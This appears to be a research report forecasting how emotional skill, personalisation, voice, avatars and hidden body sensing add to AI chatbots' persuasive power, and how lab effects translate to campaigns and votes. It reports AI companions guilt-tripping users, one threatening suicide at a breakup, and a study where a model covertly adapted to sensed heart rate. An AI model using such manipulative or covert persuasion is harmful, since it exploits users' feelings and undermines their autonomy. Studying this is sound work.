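Emotional skill could increase an AI's influence by making each conversation more persuasive, or by making people attached enough to have more of them. If every conversation counted equally, the total influence on a person would be roughly

number of conversations × share that include persuasion × effect of each.

Repeated arguments on the same subject probably have less and less effect, so the formula gives an upper limit on what extra conversations could add.

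The evidence that emotional skill makes each conversation more persuasive is weak. Emotional language didn't reliably increase donations, and giving a model psychological tactics had no measurable effect beyond that of giving it a hidden goal. In the Levers study, the listening and moral prompts were less persuasive than the basic one. None of these experiments tested a frontier model that was exceptionally good at responding to feelings, so such skill might still help, but the results give little reason to expect a large benefit.

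The evidence for attachment is better, at least for the start of the process. The friend-like chatbots made people more interested in future AI companionship. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with and diaries from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

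We can't tell from sixteen people already in such relationships how often these tactics work on everyone else. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or addiction. There could still be a persuasive effect, because it only requires people to talk to a chatbot more often, which they can do without being addicted to it.

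It is still uncertain whether friendliness makes people talk to AI more. Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of sessions in advance and paid people to attend, so their trial couldn't show whether the friendlier versions would have attracted more use. It measured what people said they wanted, as well as their behaviour at a goodbye, which didn't differ reliably between versions.

More use would also have to lead to more persuasion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the everyday assistant moved opinion by only about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If attachment had increased the number of conversations by a fifth, and each conversation had the same effect, the total would have grown by about 0.2 points. Attachment would matter much more for a companion that raised political subjects every day, but users might then like it less.

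The 2028 forecast depends only on the effect per conversation. A reasonable estimate is that emotional skill will add about 0.5 pp to a frontier model's persuasive effect, though anything from −1 to 2 pp is plausible. The range extends below zero because warm models may give way too easily, and up to 2 pp because the donation and manipulation experiments were small. If the political ratings from the four-week trial show that friend-like versions moved opinion 2 pp further than tool-like ones, the central estimate should at least double.

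## Estimating what voice, avatars and body sensing add

If someone says "fine, whatever" aloud instead of typing it, a chatbot may also detect a sigh or a long pause, and a camera might pick up a smile. Part of the small gain expected from emotional skill could therefore come from giving models more signals. The 2028 forecast covers only text conversation, so voices and avatars can't affect its outcome, but they matter for AI's wider influence because assistants increasingly speak.

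### What each channel gives a model

Voice carries tone and also lets a model time its replies. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) notes that this lets it handle interruptions and the small sounds people make to show they are listening.

A camera lets the model see facial expressions. Heart rate and pupil size mainly indicate arousal (how alert or worked up someone's body is), but not its cause. An avatar, an animated face or figure on a screen, changes only what the person sees and gives the model no new information about them.

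Persuasion experiments give little idea of how accurately current systems infer emotions from these signals. A pulse can quicken from anger, excitement or climbing stairs, and pupils also widen in dim light. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot both signals and called them "ambiguous contextual indicators". They recorded the emotional states the model inferred but didn't check whether the inferences were correct.

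Even a system with a good accuracy figure can be wrong most of the times it reports an emotion, if that emotion is uncommon. Suppose a system flags 80% of annoyed replies and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If 10 replies out of 100 are annoyed, it will correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, will be right, so a chatbot that apologised at every flag would mostly apologise to people who weren't annoyed.

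### An experiment with hidden sensors

Wei and colleagues reported their experiment in November 2026. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university and gave them a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each person chose four topics they had a clear view on, from subjects such as education and the cost of living. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, argued against their views in replies of at most two sentences.

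In two of the conversations, the software sent the model data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, the model got neither the data nor the instruction. People wore the same headset throughout, and the experimenter told them about the sensing only after the second conversation.

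| Outcome | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Persuasiveness rating after disclosure | 0.33 higher than with sensing off (could be zero) | |
| Conversations after which the person moved towards the chatbot's view | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which the person moved away from it | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
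| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Rated persuasiveness was thus 1.42 points higher with the hidden signals. Across all four conversations, opinions also shifted 0.57 points more with sensing, on a seven-point scale. That is about 9.5 pp on a 0–100 scale (interval 1 to 18), more than 20 times what personal data added in the Levers study.

### Why the result can't supply a number

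An effect that large from 24 people is a reason for caution. Given the width of the interval, the opinion result could be statistically significant only if the estimate exceeded about 8.4 pp. The experiment could therefore have detected a true gain of 2 pp only by overstating it at least fourfold. Striking effects from small experiments often shrink in larger replications, and this one may well do so too.

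The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the body signals from the effect of the instruction to use them. In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, four researchers judged replies without knowing how the model had produced them. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the signals. So the signals did change what the model wrote. But these judgements don't measure persuasion, and a reply can visibly adapt to an emotion the person doesn't feel.

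The effect may have a more mundane explanation. With sensing on, the model asserted more and used fewer question marks, and people may have found that more convincing. If so, telling a model to ask fewer questions might work just as well without sensors.

After participants were told about the sensing, their ratings of persuasiveness dropped by about 1.6 points, but there was no clear change in how far their opinions moved. One participant who knew about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Perhaps people resent being sensed but respond to the arguments anyway, which would make disclosure a weak safeguard. A study of 24 people is too small to establish this, and because disclosure always came halfway through, its effect can't be separated from the effect of having already argued with a chatbot twice.

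GPT-4 Turbo was also an old model by 2026, and its two-sentence replies left little room for facts. A frontier model that makes dozens of claims per conversation might gain less from pulse data, or it might use the data better.

The experiment justifies a larger one, especially since watches and earbuds can already collect similar signals. The most useful addition would be a group in which the model gets the same instruction but another person's heart rate and pupil data. If that group is persuaded just as much, reading the person's own body adds nothing. Until someone runs that test on a current model, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to several points, and including even a discounted version of the 9.5 pp in a forecast would be guesswork. Laws on emotion recognition may also limit where companies can use such systems.

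### Does a voice persuade better than text?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised comparison of voice and text. In the four-week trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, but not persuasion.

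The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described some benefits of voice. In a later abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the type of chatbot people were given. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. The later analysis should carry more weight, and it gives little support to the idea that voice alone makes people attached to a chatbot. However, the trial predates GPT-Live, and assistants that handle interruptions well might have more effect.

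Spoken AI can persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model that argued for feminism, argued against it or took no side. Both persuasive versions moved opinions in the intended direction, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. All three groups used voice, so the experiment can't show whether text would have persuaded more or less.

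*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in audio and text, and both were more persuasive than a control conversation. But only 24 people used audio and 32 used text on comparable topics. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between audio and text would be about 11 points. The audio group could also read a transcript, so they didn't have to rely on listening.

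Research suggests that the sound of a voice can affect how persuasive it is, though less reliably than one might expect. *Voice Persuades* (2019) argues from experiments with human speakers that tone and delivery can increase influence where persuasive wording often fails. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views. The agents all had the same prompt, but some sounded male and others female. Overall, the two were equally persuasive, but female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

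A voice can be personalised too. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Nautilus in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that people find voices similar to their own more persuasive, mostly when they have little else to judge by. The effect would probably be smaller in a long conversation full of facts, because people would have more to judge by.

Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case on 180 patients, some of whom heard medical advice in a cloned version of their own voice. Those patients scored 92.5 for compliance, compared with 86.7 for patients who heard a doctor's cloned voice and 73.2 for a control group. The patients knew which voice they were hearing, and most presumably wanted to recover. It is easier to get people to follow advice they already want than to change their minds about a political issue such as immigration.

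### The cost of speaking

Against any benefit of voice stands the fact that listening is slower than reading. In the contest with human persuaders, the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation. At 150 words a minute, an assumed but ordinary speaking pace, saying them would take

1,900 / 150 ≈ 12.7 minutes,

compared with about eight minutes to read them. In a 14-minute conversation, the person would have little more than a minute to talk.

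A voice model would therefore have to say less. If the person kept the six minutes that they previously had for thinking and typing, the model could say about 1,200 words and make about 23 claims instead of 37. Each halving of the number of claims cost roughly 2.6 pp in the contest, so the loss would be

2.6 × log₂(37/23) ≈ 1.8 pp.

People usually speak faster than they type, so they might need less time. If the person took only three minutes, the model could say 1,650 words and make 32 claims, and the loss would fall to about 0.5 pp. Displaying a transcript would reduce the loss further for anyone who read ahead. But listeners can't skim a dull passage or go back over a difficult one, so each spoken claim may persuade less than a written one.

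Speech would help human persuaders much more than AI. The elite debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute. On the phone they could speak more than four times as fast, while the AI would have to slow down to a pace people can follow. AI's lead in the contest seems to have come largely from producing words faster, so that lead could shrink or disappear in a spoken rematch, however good the AI's voice was.

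Voice might make up for lost information by building rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues allow for this but cite two large studies that suggest any gain would be modest. One found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging. The other found that skilled, non-judgemental listening in video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

An experiment could measure the two effects separately by having the same model argue with three groups for 14 minutes each. One group would read its replies at full speed, another would see the words appear at 150 a minute, and a third would hear them. If losing information weakens persuasion, the slow-text group will change their views less than the full-speed group. If voice builds persuasive rapport, the group that hears the model will change their views more than the slow-text group. The second comparison could overstate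 the effect of voice, because waiting for words to appear is irritating, so the researchers should also ask participants to rate how much they learned and how well understood they felt. Rapport should make people feel better understood without raising their ratings of how much they learned.

Petition signatures or donations would also be worth measuring. Facts about the issue were the least effective way of getting signatures, so saying less might reduce a voice model's effect on signatures less than its effect on other outcomes.

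### Adding a face

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026) compared avatars directly with text. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs, in which one option had less packaging, but they did not buy anything.

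Compared with no conversation, the avatars increased the number of greener choices by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four, while the text chatbot had no effect. The most informative comparison is between the chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, because they had the same facts and similar instructions. People who talked to the avatar made about 10 more greener choices in every hundred than people who used the chatbot (interval 3 to 17). The avatar had a face and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

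Her advantage was much less clear on environmental attitudes, where it was equivalent to 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale (interval −1.3 to 4.8). None of the chatbots or avatars made people more willing to donate part of a bonus to a climate cause or to share climate information.

The text chatbot's lack of effect is odd, because text chatbots in other experiments have moved opinions by around 10 percentage points. The instructions probably explain some of this. All the chatbots and avatars kept their turns short and, apart from one comparison about refills, gave figures only when asked, which removed much of what makes text persuasive. An avatar that is more persuasive than a terse chatbot might still be less persuasive than a chatbot that can write 300 words at a time.

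About two months later, half the participants returned. Only those who had talked to the whale still made significantly more green choices than the control group (0.66 more out of four). But some of them had talked to it again in the meantime, and direct comparisons didn't show that the whale worked better than the other avatars. It may have been more memorable. After the first conversation, 22 of the 97 people who talked to the whale mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their feedback, compared with one person in all the other groups combined.

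Other evidence suggests that a face adds little to a voice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of Future You, a simulation of the user's future self, had similar effects. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated voice-only agents higher than agents that also had a virtual body, both for trust (an average of 7.5 out of 10 against 7.05) and for effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These differences in raw averages could easily be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit from the body.

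Hamada and Gu have built software that could test this properly. It adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant and moves the avatar's mouth in time with the sound, so researchers can randomly show or hide the face without changing the voice. They have not yet run a study with it. The measured effect of the face would include any changes in the conversation itself, because people may say different things to a face and get different answers.

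A rough estimate of what voice and an avatar add together can start from the 1.8 pp difference in attitudes between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot. Both kept their turns short, so this difference mostly leaves out the effect of a talkative text model conveying less information when it speaks. Subtracting the estimated 0.5 to 1.8 pp for that loss leaves a gain of 0 to 1.3 pp. A central estimate of 0.5 pp seems reasonable, but the avatar study is uncertain enough that anything from −3 to 4 pp is plausible. The gain could be larger for quick choices, such as which shampoo to pick.

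## Testing whether the gains combine

On the estimates so far, personal data would add about 1 pp to the persuasive effect of a text conversation in 2028, and emotional skill would add about 0.5 pp. If the two gains add, they come to 1.5 pp, half of the 3 pp that the 2028 forecast requires. The rest would have to come from larger separate gains or from an interaction effect, which is the difference between the combined gain and the sum of the separate gains. If the separate estimates are right, the interaction effect would have to be about +1.5 pp.

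### Four ways two gains could combine

Suppose a plain chatbot moves opinion by 10 percentage points, a version with personal data by 12 and a version with emotional skill by 11. The effect of a chatbot with both features depends on how the gains combine.

| How the gains combine | Effect with both features | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| They add | 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 pp | 0 |
| They multiply | 10 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 13.2 pp | +0.2 pp |
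| They substitute for each other | 12 pp | −1 pp |
| They run into a shared limit of 12.5 pp | 12.5 pp | −0.5 pp |

The gains from personalisation and emotional intelligence should add together if the two help in unrelated ways, with neither making the other easier. For example, personal data might lead a chatbot to talk to a commuter about train fares, while emotional skill helps it notice that she dislikes being lectured.

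Multiplication makes sense if persuasion takes two steps, because a person has to take a reply seriously before its argument can work. If emotional skill gets more people past the first step, a better argument will sway more of them. But with gains as small as those expected for 2028, multiplying is almost the same as adding. Starting from 14 pp, gains of 1 pp and 0.5 pp would produce an interaction of only

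1 × 0.5 / 14 ≈ 0.04 pp.

For an interaction of 1.5 pp, the two effects would have to depend on each other more strongly. For example, personal references might put people off when the chatbot is cold but persuade them when it is friendly.

Personalisation and emotional intelligence would substitute for each other if both mainly made people feel understood. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing. Conversely, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found in *Personalized to Persuade* that references to a person's job or hobbies raised the rated warmth of a neutral chatbot by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but that of a friendly one by only 0.1. The two features can also provide the same information, since a model that reads someone's reactions well may soon learn what it would have learned from a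 personal profile.

A shared limit could exist because people will only change their minds so far in one sitting, or because they run out of time to read. Such a limit would fit the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where combining every strategy raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy.

Substitution and a shared limit both make the interaction negative, but a shared limit would also reduce the gains from other improvements, such as better facts. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the experiment with a less persuasive chatbot. If the plain chatbot in the example moved people by only 8 pp, both gains would fit under a shared limit of 12.5 pp and the interaction would disappear. If the features were substitutes, the interaction would still be −1 pp.

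### A two-by-two experiment

To measure the interaction, researchers would randomly assign people to four versions of the same model: one with neither feature, one with personal data only, one with emotional adaptation only, and one with both. The interaction effect is then

(both − emotional only) − (personal only − neither).

The interaction is what personal data adds to a chatbot that already adapts to feelings, minus what it adds to a plain one. If the plain chatbot moved opinion by 14 pp, one with only personal data by 15 pp, one with only emotional adaptation by 14.5 pp and one with both by 17 pp, the interaction would be (17 − 14.5) − (15 − 14) = 1.5 pp. The combined gain over the plain version would be 3 pp, just enough to meet the forecast.

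A positive interaction can appear even when the combination is no more persuasive than the plain version. This happens when each feature reduces persuasion alone but the two together have no net effect, so readers need to see the averages for all four versions (plain, each feature alone, and both together).

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) is a good model for switching features on and off separately. The researchers put instructions about tone and personal facts in separate parts of the prompt, and kept the chatbot's recommendation and evidence the same. An AI judge that didn't know which version had produced each transcript then confirmed that all versions used about the same amount of evidence.

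For the 2028 forecast, researchers should count the claims each version makes but not require the counts to match. A chatbot that devotes half its reply to sympathy has less room for facts, and the result should include the effect of that.

Defining "emotional adaptation off" is harder. Frontier models respond to people's feelings without being told to, and a model instructed to ignore them would be unusually cold and easy to outperform. The fairest comparison is probably the ordinary model with a good persuasion prompt. Testing the forecast's other threshold, 18 percentage points, would also require a fifth group that has a neutral chat.

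### Why the experiment has to be so large

The interaction is hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences. If final ratings have a standard deviation of s, and each group has n people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is s × √(2/n) for a difference between two groups. For the interaction, which combines the chance errors of four groups, it is s × √(4/n). An experiment has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when the true effect, d, is about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

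n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² for a difference between two groups, and

n = 4 × (2.8 × s / d)² for an interaction.

The table again assumes a standard deviation of 20 points. A "main effect" is the gain from one feature, averaged across the cases where the other is on and off.

| What the experiment should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 pp | 250 with the feature and 250 without |
| Main effect of 1 pp | 6,300 with the feature and 6,300 without |
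| Combined gain of 3 pp over the plain version | 700 in each of two groups |
| Interaction of 1.5 pp | 5,600 in each of four groups |
| Interaction of 1 pp | 12,500 in each of four groups |

Detecting an interaction of 1 percentage point (pp) takes about 50,000 people, four times as many as detecting a main effect of the same size. An interaction of 1.5 pp would take about 22,000, which a well-funded team could manage. Checking the forecast takes far fewer people, because it only requires comparing the full system with the plain one.

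A forecaster learns almost nothing from a small study that finds no significant interaction. Suppose she thinks the true interaction is equally likely to be zero or 1.5 pp, and an experiment with 100 people in each group finds nothing significant. That would happen 95% of the time if the true value were zero and 93% if it were 1.5 pp, so she should lower her probability for 1.5 pp only from 50% to 49.6%. With 5,600 people in each group, the same result should lower it to about 17%.

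A significant result from the smaller experiment would also mislead her. An estimate would have to be at least 7.8 pp to reach significance, which is more than five times the true interaction if that is 1.5 pp.

### What the trials have found

No published trial seems to have varied personal data and emotional skill independently, measured persuasion, and recruited enough people to detect an interaction of realistic size. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues reviewed studies comparing AI and human persuaders and found only one that explicitly used personalisation. They left how personalisation interacts with other factors to future research.

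The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the gains combine. Its 407 British participants read that a fictional city wanted a new flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. The personalised version explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis.

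| Average fall in confidence in the experts (0–100 scale) | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No personal references | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Personal references | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain chatbot was the most persuasive. The version with both features was 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The interaction of 11.7 points (interval 2.3 to 21.1), after adjustment for participants' characteristics, is therefore not strong support for combining the features.

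Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background may suit a warm chatbot but seem out of place from a neutral one. That would be the stronger kind of dependence the forecast requires, but here warmth only offset the loss of persuasiveness that personalisation caused in neutral answers. They also note that the personalised answers were about 21 words longer and that none of the extra words were about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because personalisation lengthened the warm answers just as much without making them less persuasive.

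This result is a poor basis for a forecast. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was at least about 13 points, far larger than anyone should expect. The features made no clear difference to decisions either. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. The chatbot also used praise and emojis whatever the person was feeling, so they don't count as emotional skill.

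Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It matched its tone to some participants' personalities, tied its arguments to other participants' age, job, income and values, and did both or neither for the rest.

Personal facts raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%. Matching the tone raised it from 41% to 53%, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The interaction had an odds ratio of 0.67, which would mean that personal facts increased the odds of a change by a smaller factor when the tone matched too. The interval ran from 0.23 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with either heavy substitution or strong reinforcement. On a logarithmic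 scale, that interval is twice as wide as the one for personal facts alone, as the sample-size formula predicts.

Even the main effect of personal facts is hard to generalise to political opinion. The researchers had chosen companies that were about equally attractive, so a slight nudge could change how participants ranked them. When participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, personal facts made almost no difference to how far those ratings moved towards the AI's view.

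The most useful data may already exist in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly varied both memory and friendliness and whose political ratings are still unpublished. About 800 people discussed politics with a clearly friend-like or tool-like chatbot, roughly 200 for each combination of friendliness and memory. With one conversation per person, the margin of error for the interaction between friendliness and memory would be about 5.5 percentage points. With 20 conversations each, it could fall to as little as 1.2 points, depending on how similar each person's changes of opinion are from day to day. That would be precise enough to make a large interaction look unlikely, though it still wouldn't measure emotional skill.

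Other trials are relevant but don't show whether the gains combine. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group a chatbot with memory and another a chatbot with a questionnaire profile, but no group got both. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial that combined text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice each with three kinds of conversation topic, but not with personal data. Two other teams, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, and Wei and colleagues, ran persuasion experiments that tested their added features only together. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues varied personal data and eight persuasion strategies, so researchers could reanalyse the data to check whether personal data helps more when the strategy is to listen before arguing.

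### How combinations come to look better than they are

A combined system will look impressive if researchers compare it with a weak baseline. Dalmiere and colleagues personalised all of their persuasive texts and none of their neutral ones, so their experiment can't show what personalisation contributed. They also cite the 81.2% increase in odds from the GPT-4 debates as an advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data", but don't mention that this persuader was human.

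Yazan and colleagues describe a case where a better comparison changed the conclusion. Hause Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every persuasive chatbot had personal data, and personalisation ranked as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. They then ran a fourth experiment that included an unpersonalised chatbot, and found no significant difference between the personalised and unpersonalised versions.

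Ratings of persuasiveness also don't reliably measure changes in opinion or behaviour. In both experiments by Caffier and colleagues, the effect of personalisation on rated persuasiveness clearly depended on whether AI or a human had written the appeal, but its effect on donations did not differ significantly between the two. Ratings can miss influence too. The personal facts that Rahman and colleagues used changed people's rankings without any detectable change in how correct, trustworthy or likeable they found the AI.

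Adding gains measured in different populations can produce a total that applies to nobody. Suppose personal data adds 4 pp only among young people, and emotional skill adds 4 pp only among older people. A study of personal data in students and a study of emotional skill in pensioners would each show a gain of 4 pp. Someone who added the two would expect a gain of 8 pp from a chatbot with both features, but the gain would be only 4 pp in either group.

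The estimates of 1 pp for personal data and 0.5 pp for emotional skill come from different people and tasks, so their sum is rough. The trials don't provide a usable estimate of the interaction between the two, so zero is the most sensible central estimate, with anything from −1 to 1.5 pp plausible. The two gains seem at least as likely to overlap as to reinforce each other, because a frontier model can already learn a good deal about a person from what they type. A combined gain of 3 pp would therefore need an interaction at the top of that range or a larger gain from one feature alone, most likely from months of memory.

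## Converting laboratory effects into real-world influence

A chatbot that gained the full 3 percentage points from personalisation and emotional skill could still do very little for the campaign that bought it, because most people would never talk to it. In nearly all experiments so far, participants were paid to talk to the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a campaign has to reach people and get them to reply, and any change in their views has to last long enough to matter.

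A rough conversion multiplies four numbers:

influence = people contacted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

Petitions make the simplest example, because the outcome is an action and a signature doesn't fade. Imagine that a charity texts a million people and 1% of them complete a chat with its chatbot. If the chat raises signing by 19.7 pp, the average in the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the charity gains

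1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.197 × 1 = 1,970 extra signatures.

An effect of nearly 20 percentage points shrinks to 0.2 percentage points when averaged over everyone the charity texted. The table compares the least and most effective strategies in the same experiment at different engagement rates.

| Share who complete a chat | Weakest strategy (16.2 pp) | Average (19.7 pp) | Best strategy (23.7 pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
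| 0.2% | 324 | 394 | 474 |
| 1% | 1,620 | 1,970 | 2,370 |
| 2% | 3,240 | 3,940 | 4,740 |
| 10% | 16,200 | 19,700 | 23,700 |

Switching from the worst strategy to the best adds 46% more signatures, while raising engagement from 0.2% to 2% multiplies them by ten. Doubling persuasiveness or engagement would have the same effect on signatures, but engagement varies far more and has much more room to grow. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage.

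Personalisation and emotional skill might therefore matter more for getting people to start a conversation than for persuading them during it. If a text about trees named the recipient's own street and raised engagement from 1% to 1.5%, the charity would gain another 985 signatures. Raising the effect of each chat by 1 percentage point instead would add 100. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI personalisation raises reply rates in this way.

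The example also assumes that unpaid people would respond to the chat as the paid participants did. Unpaid people might respond more, since most of the extra signatures in the experiments came from existing supporters, and a charity can reach its supporters by texting its mailing list. But many of those supporters would have signed after a plain request, and the formula should count only the signatures that the chat added.

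### What campaigns and companies report

The 1% in the example is close to the rate reported by Vector Political, a company that runs AI text conversations for campaigns. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that by July the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which implies that 0.5–2% of recipients have a conversation of that length.

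Another campaign did worse. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports that only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed for an hour or more, which is roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of everyone targeted. But the petition chats averaged only seven minutes, so the share who talked long enough to be open to persuasion was probably higher than that.

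Some fundraising figures come from companies selling a product. According to CMOtech, these companies reported that nearly 71,000 texts in a campaign focused on Washington had a 2% response rate and brought in 115 contributions, about one for every 620 texts. Nearly 14% of the people who engaged reportedly became donors. If each text went to a different person, 14% of those who replied would be almost 200 donors, so "engaged" presumably means something narrower than "replied". The figures include no comparison group, and some of these donors would surely have given after an ordinary text.

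A better model can do little to persuade people who ignore the first message. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends that message, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Many of the conversations that follow have a main purpose other than persuasion. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign used chatbots to help people feel listened to. Campaigns also use them to record what voters care about.

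### Why opinion points are not votes

The petition calculation doesn't work for points on an opinion scale, because points don't correspond to a number of people. Suppose a chatbot raises 10,000 people's support for a bypass by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If they all started at 20, they end at 30 and still vote against it. If they all started at 45, they end at 55 and all change sides. Multiplying 10,000 by 10% gives 1,000 votes, which is wrong in both cases.

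Researchers can only count how many people change sides by recording it directly. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's lead among these opponents averaged 16.5 percentage points, while its lead among all participants was only 4.6 to 8.2 points on the opinion scale. Reading those scale points as a percentage of votes would give too low an estimate here and too high an estimate in the example of people who start at 20.

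People choose candidates for many reasons, so changing their position on one policy may not change their vote. Experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, came closer to measuring effects on voting because they measured support for candidates. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that backed one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, described in Scientific American, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which the AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

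David Rand, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the AI moved people by "a couple of percentage points" towards its candidate. He called this "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. Part of the effect remained a month later.

That is about a fifth of the effect that chatbots typically have on policy questions in the larger British experiments. People know much more about a presidential candidate than about most policies, and party loyalty probably holds many of them in place. If 1% of the electorate had such a conversation, the average preference across the whole electorate would move by

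2 × 0.01 = 0.02 points.

Averaging scale points over a larger population in this way is legitimate, but it doesn't give a number of votes. The elections in these experiments were real, but the researchers recruited the participants, so the results don't show how many voters would choose to have the conversation.

### How much of the effect lasts

A changed opinion has to last until the person acts on it. Hackenburg and colleagues' Levers study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

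| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (interval −1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

At follow-up, the AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans, down from 5.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, which makes the comparison fairly trustworthy.

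The two studies together suggest that most of the loss happens early. If opinions lost the same fraction every month, an effect that had fallen to 39% after one month would be down to about 0.01% after ten:

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001.

The contest's 14% is far above that. A curve that falls steeply and then flattens (share left = 0.39 × t^−0.44, where t is in months) passes through both results and implies that about a quarter of the effect is left after three months. The curve is only a rough guide, because the studies used different models and issues, and the long-term share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

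A chat one month before polling day may be nearly three times as useful to a campaign as the same chat ten months before. But rival campaigns are also texting voters in that last month, which may offset some of the gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted. Some of the early drop could well have come from participants who had agreed out of politeness and later stopped doing so, in which case the AI initially changed fewer minds than the first measurement suggests.

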